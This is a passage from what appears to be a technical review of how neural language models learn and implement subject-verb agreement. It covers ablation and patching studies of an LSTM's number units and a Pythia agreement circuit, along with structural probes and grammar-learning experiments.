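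Researchers can connect the two kinds of experiment by removing a cue from ordinary text and retraining. Yamaguchi and colleagues came close to this with their control networks, which learned from real English without the sentences that give direct evidence for the right rule, and scored 56% at best. That text still had natural pairings of subjects and verbs, but they apparently did not lead the networks to the rule. This does not refute Hobbs and McCoy, because the filter also removed congruent sentences such as "the dog on the couch barks", which Hobbs and McCoy's networks learned from. A better test would keep the congruent sentences and remove only those with an attractor.

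Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained transformers, LSTMs and n-gram models on 10 to 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a child hears. The training sets of up to 50 million words were mostly transcribed speech. The researchers did not test subject-verb agreement, but they did test question formation and three other constructions that linguists have used to argue for innate syntax. The neural models scored above chance after 10 million words, then improved more slowly than children do as the amount of text grew. Building in biases based on human cognition raised their scores on general grammar tests but did not consistently help with the four constructions.

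Hobbs and McCoy cite earlier work in which both children and networks trained on speech to children still made agreement attraction errors. The exponent measured in speech to children, 1.43, is almost the same as the one that worked best in the artificial grammar. But real speech has a much larger vocabulary than the grammar, many verbs that do not show number, and some agreement errors, any of which could make the rule harder to learn.

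## Using the sentences to find the mechanism inside a model

Accuracy scores can't always show which rule a model follows, so researchers also change part of its internal activity while it processes a sentence and check whether its choice of verb changes.

### Changing one word, then one part of the network

Template sentences suit these experiments because a program can generate pairs that differ in a single word. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" are the same length and differ only in the second word, so any difference in the network's activity between them must come from the subject's number.

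In an ablation, the researcher removes one component's contribution by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many sentences, then tests whether the network still favors the correct verb. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on "The key to the cabinet" but replaces one component's activity with its activity from "The keys to the cabinet". If the network now favors "are", that component carries the subject's number and the rest of the network uses it.

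Swapping a component's activity between two sentences gives more specific evidence than ablating the component, which may damage the network in some general way. The swapped-in activity comes from a normal sentence, and the sentence pair determines which verb form should become more likely. Separate results for SS, SP, PS and PP then show whether the component carries the number of the subject or of the most recent noun.

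### Two number units in an LSTM

In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues studied the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia, which has two layers of 650 units each. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured the model's accuracy on their template sentences. Only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to about chance in the difficult incongruent conditions. In the table, a dash means a loss of less than 10 points.

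| Sentences | Condition | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | SS | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | SP | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | PS | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | PP | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | SP | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | PS | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
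| The boy openly and deliberately greets | S | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | P | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues | mixed | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Removing unit 776 caused large losses only with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 only with singular ones. As the last row shows, a researcher who had only the Wikipedia sentences would have found the plural unit and missed the singular one. The template results suggest this is because unit 988 is essential mainly when a plural noun follows a singular subject, and an average over mixed sentences can hide an effect limited to one condition.

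### How the units hold a number

Each LSTM unit has a stored value, C, and an output, h. At each word t, it updates them as follows:

C_t = f_t × C_{t−1} + i_t × N_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(C_t)

N is a candidate for the new stored value and lies between −1 and 1. The network recomputes three gates at every word, each between 0 and 1. The forget gate f controls how much of the old value remains, the input gate i controls how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o controls how much of the stored value reaches the rest of the network. When f = 1 and i = 0, the stored value stays the same whatever the next word is.

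Lakretz and colleagues tracked these gates in the singular unit, 988, on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets":

1. At "boy", the forget gate closes, which clears the old value. The input gate opens, and the unit stores a negative value that stands for "singular". After a plural subject such as "boys", the input gate stays shut.
2. During "near the cars", the forget gate stays open and the input gate stays almost closed, so the plural "cars" can't overwrite the stored value.
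3. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's connections to singular verb forms have negative weights, so the negative value raises the probability of "greets".

The plural unit, 776, does the same for plural subjects. The units depart from this scheme only in that the input gate stays partly open at the word right after the subject. The researchers speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

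Accuracy on the simple tasks held up when any one unit was removed, so other units must also carry number over short distances. To find out how, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the activity at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988. They then applied it at later words in incongruent sentences. It worked well up to the "the" before the second noun, but at the second noun, "cars", it ranked almost every sentence the wrong way round, because the rest of the network had switched to the number of the most recent noun. Ten units in the second layer each behaved this way, and removing them lowered accuracy on the simple tasks more than removing random sets of ten did.

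The same network therefore contains both a linear heuristic and a mechanism that preserves the subject's number. Even when the network chose the wrong verb, units 776 and 988 almost always held the correct number, so its errors may occur when the short-range units outweigh them. A score on incongruent sentences measures the balance between the two mechanisms, so a network can score low and still have the one that preserves the subject's number.

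### The unit that follows the open clause

To find what controls when the gates open and close, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure, using 1,303 generated sentences with varied structures. They labelled each word with the number of phrases still open at that point and chose words so that this number did not simply rise with position in the sentence. A linear model predicted the number well from the network's activity (R² = 0.85), with much of its weight on a small group of units.

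The activity of one of these, unit 1150, rose across the whole stretch from subject to verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb, or two nouns and two verbs, came between them. Its connections to the two number units were also extreme. Those to their forget gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming connection, and those to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes both number units toward keeping their value and blocking input from new nouns. When its activity turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes them toward taking in a new value.

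The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than for the number units. Removing the group of structure-tracking units significantly reduced accuracy on "The boy near the cars greets" and on three other test sets with intervening nouns, while the loss on "The boys near the car greet" was marginal (p = 0.052). But removing units one at a time identified only units 776 and 988, so the evidence that unit 1150 is the controller comes from its activity and connections.

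Still, this evidence goes further than the accuracy scores, which are also consistent with a rule of remembering the first noun. A network that kept the first noun's number only until the next verb would drop it inside a relative clause, but unit 1150 stays active there. The researchers later used this mechanism to predict the failure on nested sentences.

Hao examined the same LSTM by taking the difference between the scores of the two verb forms and dividing it among the earlier words according to how much each contributed. Across Marvin and Linzen's patterns, accuracy tended to be higher where the subject more often received the largest share (correlation 0.65). When the network chose the wrong verb, the two nouns usually had similar shares. Across object relative clauses, however, the largest share went to the verb inside the clause, and the subject received the largest share in only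 16% to 20% of sentences. Hao concludes that the network can't handle this pattern and does slightly better than chance there because of a shortcut. This method gives weaker evidence than an intervention, but it shows that one network can draw on different words in different templates.

### An agreement circuit in a transformer

Besides attention heads, a transformer has blocks of neurons that process each word position separately. A circuit is a set of these heads and neurons that together produce a behavior. An agreement circuit has to detect the subject's number, carry it to the last word before the verb, and raise the probability of the right verb form.

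Yao and colleagues looked for this circuit in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers with 8 attention heads and 8,192 neurons each, and in ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. They define two measures of how much a set of components matters. Let b be "The key to the cabinet" and s be "The keys to the cabinet". The agreement gap G is the average log-probability of b's verb ("is") minus that of s's verb ("are"). G_b is the gap after b, and G_s is the gap after s, which is negative if the model agrees correctly. Then:

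Necessity = (G_b − G_avg) / G_b

Sufficiency = (G_b − G_swap) / (G_b − G_s)

G_avg is the gap after b when the components have their average activity, and G_swap is the gap after b when they have the activity they had for s. Necessity is 100% if the preference for the right verb disappears when the components have their average activity. Sufficiency is 100% if swapping only these components' activity changes the verb preference as much as swapping the subject.

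For the final circuit in Pythia-1b, G_b is 3.48 and G_s is −3.48. Averaging the circuit's activity cuts the gap to 0.76, so necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%. Swapping its activity moves the gap to −2.29, so the model now scores "are" above "is" after "The key to the cabinet". Sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

### A stable score over a changing mechanism

All the models learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000. Yao and colleagues then tracked the components behind it. They ranked the neurons at the subject's position using a method from *RelP* (2025), which multiplies each neuron's activity by the effect that a small change in it would have on the gap. Because this only estimates a neuron's effect, they intervened on the top-ranked neurons and counted how many it took to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The table shows the count for Pythia-1b, and the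 leading attention head with the lower of its two scores.

| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Leading head | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

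The circuit shrank mostly by losing neurons. All 21 neurons in it at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000. Early in training, these 21 neurons mainly sent information to the head in layer 15 or received it from that head, and later they interacted with the head in layer 13. Agreement accuracy fell only slightly over the same period, so accuracy alone would not reveal this reorganization.

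The smaller models followed a similar course. They needed 345 to 766 neurons at step 2,000, and the eight runs without training problems needed 6 to 58 at the end. In the other two runs, the training loss spiked late in training, and the number of neurons needed jumped at the same point. In one of these two, the model also lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and then relearned it. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs. The neuron counts are estimates. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, the count for Pythia-1b rises again at the last step, but the early drop is much larger than this uncertainty.

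Yao and colleagues can't yet explain why circuits shrink. They suggest that a model first assembles a loose set of components that happen to help, which then serves as a scaffold for a more specialized circuit. Whatever the cause, a mechanism found in one finished model may differ from the one it used earlier in training, or from the one in another run with the same accuracy.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

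For the final version of Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built the smallest circuit they could. They started with 21 promising neurons and dropped three whose removal made almost no difference. The remaining 18 neurons work with head 7 of layer 13:

- Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 act at the subject's position. They are strongly active on plural nouns and nearly inactive on singular nouns, much as they are on words that aren't nouns.
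- The head carries the result to the last word before the verb. A single direction among the 256 dimensions of its output accounts for essentially its whole effect on agreement.
- Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 act at that last word. Three promote the right verb form, and five oppose it. Averaging out the five opposing neurons widens the agreement gap by 25%.

Using all 114,688 neurons in the same layers and positions, along with the head, only raises necessity from 78% to 83% and sufficiency from 83% to 88%. The circuit therefore captures most of this route's effect with fewer neurons.

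The researchers acknowledge that the selected components are not the model's whole agreement mechanism. They left out the first layer's neurons because averaging them harmed the model's predictions generally, but they suggest that those neurons may construct the number signal. They also left out a second, weaker head and neurons at the preposition, although both carry some information about number. By the end of training, the main head draws part of its signal from the preposition instead of the subject. The selection also involved judgment at several points, so another team might choose a somewhat different set.

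### From one template to others

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase. They then measured it on other patterns, on new words, and on 80 beginnings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each beginning, they wrote a counterpart whose subject had the opposite number. The first two rows of words below the WikiText row use the original pattern with different vocabulary.

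| Test sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Simple | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
| 13 new subject nouns | The lawyer near the doctors | – | 82% |
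| 36 new verb pairs | runs/run, knows/know | – | 85% |
| Phrase before the sentence | At the office, the guard near the doctors | – | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | – | 42% |

The transfer to new words is strong evidence that the circuit handles number in general rather than particular noun-verb pairs. When the phrase "At the office" put another noun before the subject, the model still favored the right verb, and a swap at the subject's position still changed its choice. A rule of agreeing with the first noun would not predict this.

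When the adverb "often" came before the verb, however, swapping the circuit had only half its usual effect. The model itself agreed as well as before, with a gap of 3.70 compared with 3.48, so other components must contribute to agreement after "often". Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons that promote the verb forms are specialized for positions right after a noun phrase. The template had always placed the verb there, so the original sentences could not have revealed this.

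Though called natural, the WikiText sentences also closely resemble the template. All 80 begin with "The" followed by the subject noun, and most continue with a prepositional phrase. In the two relative-clause patterns, the noun inside the clause is always singular, which leaves out the SP condition. The results show that the circuit works on sentences other than those used to find it, but they don't cover verbs inside a relative clause or sentences with nested dependencies.

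Yao and colleagues also took circuit activity from a sentence of one pattern and inserted it into a sentence of another pattern with the opposite subject number. Sufficiency was only 53% to 59% when activity from the simple pattern was inserted into the other patterns, but 85% to 93% in the other direction. The number signal in "The guard" seems to lack something that the model adds when more words follow the subject.

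### One route for neighbors, another for distance

Several other studies find a similar difference between verbs that directly follow their subjects and verbs that don't. Finlayson and colleagues measured the causal effect of individual neurons in several pretrained models and found that the models used one of two mechanisms, depending on the sentence structure. The models relied on similar neurons for sentences with similar structures. Larger models did not necessarily prefer the right verb more strongly.

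*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) adds detail by using features in place of neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits the model's activity into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. The circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase and across a relative clause share over 85% of their features. Both contain features that detect the subject's number and others that respond to the word that opens the intervening phrase or clause, such as a preposition or "that". At the end of a relative clause, attention carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Agreement inside a relative clause, where the verb directly follows its subject, has the same simple structure as "The author laughs".

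This grouping reflects the distance between subject and verb more than traditional grammatical categories. It also matches the LSTM's division into long-range and short-range units, even though the two kinds of network are very different. It suggests that the model uses at least two mechanisms for agreement, rather than one general rule or a separate mechanism for each template.

Some of these components also serve other kinds of agreement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports overlapping units for subject-verb agreement, agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to, and agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "these books". Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax share more agreement units.

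*Beyond Patching* reaches a partly similar result for GPT-2 Small with a method that doesn't need contrasting pairs. It compares how the model's parameters would have to change for several paraphrases of a prompt and keeps only what the paraphrases have in common. Three versions of the agreement task relied on similar components. Two components that the method classed as specialized for agreement helped with all three versions but not with numerical comparison or factual recall. They also helped with two gendered-pronoun tasks, so the components labeled an "agreement circuit" may have a broader function, such as matching grammatical features between words.

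### Reading a sentence tree from the model's activity

Another approach is to look for a sentence's syntax tree in the model's internal word representations. A structural probe is a linear transformation of these representations, trained so that the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree. Researchers then reconstruct the tree by connecting the closest words. The probes' high accuracy on ordinary text has encouraged the view that language models represent syntax.

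Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested such probes on 80,000 template sentences. They had trained the probes on annotated web text, using the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and the corresponding layer of a large BERT. On sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link the verb to the nearer noun as well as the subject, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. Inserting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 points, and accuracy fell further with each added prepositional phrase.

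The probe also reversed the usual effect of attractors, doing worse when the last noun matched the subject's number than when it differed. This makes sense if the probe relies partly on whether a noun and verb could go together, because a mismatch rules out the wrong noun. In a test of verb choice, the same mismatch makes the task harder. The two methods therefore measure different things, and agreement accuracy should not serve as a check on a probe.

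Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training text join neighboring words, which may have biased the probe toward short links. The trees may also be present in a form that a linear transformation can't recover, or the models may not represent them fully. We can't tell from a failed probe which explanation is correct. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the tree, because probing doesn't change anything inside the model. The swap experiments provide better evidence of whether the model uses it.

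*Derivational Probing* (2025) tries to connect the two kinds of evidence in BERT. BERT generally builds small units such as subject phrases in its lower layers and links them to the main verb in higher layers. The paper then tests 1,000 pairs adapted from Marvin and Linzen, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes". Errors tended to occur when the links to the main verb formed too early in the smaller BERT and too late in the larger one. But the two models made only 16 and 17 errors, so a few sentences could easily have produced this pattern by chance.

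### Separate neurons for hierarchical and linear rules

Evidence that models process hierarchical rules with dedicated components would support the hierarchical account of agreement. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) tested six models with up to 70 billion parameters on 18 small grammars in English, Italian and Japanese. Half of the grammars followed normal sentence structure, as in "a woman reads a chapter". The other half mostly followed rules about word position that no human language uses, such as inserting "doesn't" at a fixed place or reversing the whole sentence. The models saw ten labelled examples, then judged whether a new sentence was grammatical.

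For each grammar, the researchers identified the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Pairs of hierarchical grammars shared significantly more of these neurons than pairs made up of one hierarchical and one linear grammar. Averaging out the neurons for hierarchical grammars reduced accuracy on those grammars more than averaging out the neurons for linear ones did. This difference was clear in four of the six models, but not in Llama 2 or the smallest Qwen 2, and it only sometimes held in Japanese. The same neurons also mattered when made-up words replaced the English ones, so they don't respond only to familiar text.

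The study has limited relevance to agreement. Its task was to judge sentences, which the researchers note may make a model more sensitive to grammatical structure in general. A linear heuristic for agreement, such as matching the verb to the most recent noun, also operates on ordinary English and is quite unlike reversing a sentence. The ungrammatical sentences further weaken the contrast between hierarchical and linear grammars. In the hierarchical grammars, they differ from the correct sentences only in the order of the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a", so a model could reject them by detecting an article at the end, without representing any phrase. The study is good evidence that models treat ordinary and impossible grammars differently, but it doesn't show how they find the subject of a verb.

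### Which noun, and not only which number

Interventions can answer some questions that accuracy scores cannot. They show that the LSTM used a linear heuristic alongside a longer-lasting memory, and that transformers reuse many of the same components across templates. But the main question in this debate is how a model determines which noun is the subject, and the evidence on that is weaker than the precise circuit diagrams suggest.

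The LSTM seems to track agreement with a running record rather than a tree. It stores one grammatical number until unit 1150 marks the end of the dependency. In Pythia-1b, the circuit explains how the subject's number reaches the verb, but not how the attention head selects "guard" rather than "doctors". The ten neurons at the subject's position respond to plural nouns in general, so they presumably respond to a plural attractor too. The choice between the nouns must happen elsewhere, perhaps in whatever determines where the head attends.

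The design of the sentences helps to explain this gap. "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors" have the same phrase structure. A component that represented only that structure would have the same activity in both, so swapping that activity between them would change nothing and the component's sufficiency would be zero. Its activity would also be nearly the same in every sentence of the template, so replacing it with the template's average would change little and its necessity would be close to zero. Both measures can therefore barely detect such a component, although it is the kind that a hierarchical rule needs most. Lakretz and colleagues found unit 1150 because they searched for it with sentences of many different structures.

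Changing the template can also change the circuit that researchers find. *Beyond Patching* cites studies in which different contrasting sentences led to different circuits for the same task, and others in which a circuit found on one fixed template did not always hold for paraphrases. A circuit is specific to a model, a set of sentences and a way of measuring, and the adverb result shows that a small change in the sentences can expose parts missing from the circuit.

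A template grammar could supply pairs that vary the structure and keep the nouns the same. "The bankers near the officer" needs "smile", while "The bankers knew the officer" needs "smiles". If swapping a component's activation between these two beginnings changed the preferred verb, that component would help determine which noun is the subject of the next verb. As a control, the same swap between "The banker near the officer" and "The banker knew the officer" should leave the verb singular, because both nouns are singular. A component that passed both tests in many patterns, including nested ones, would be much stronger evidence for a hierarchical rule than one that only carries number.
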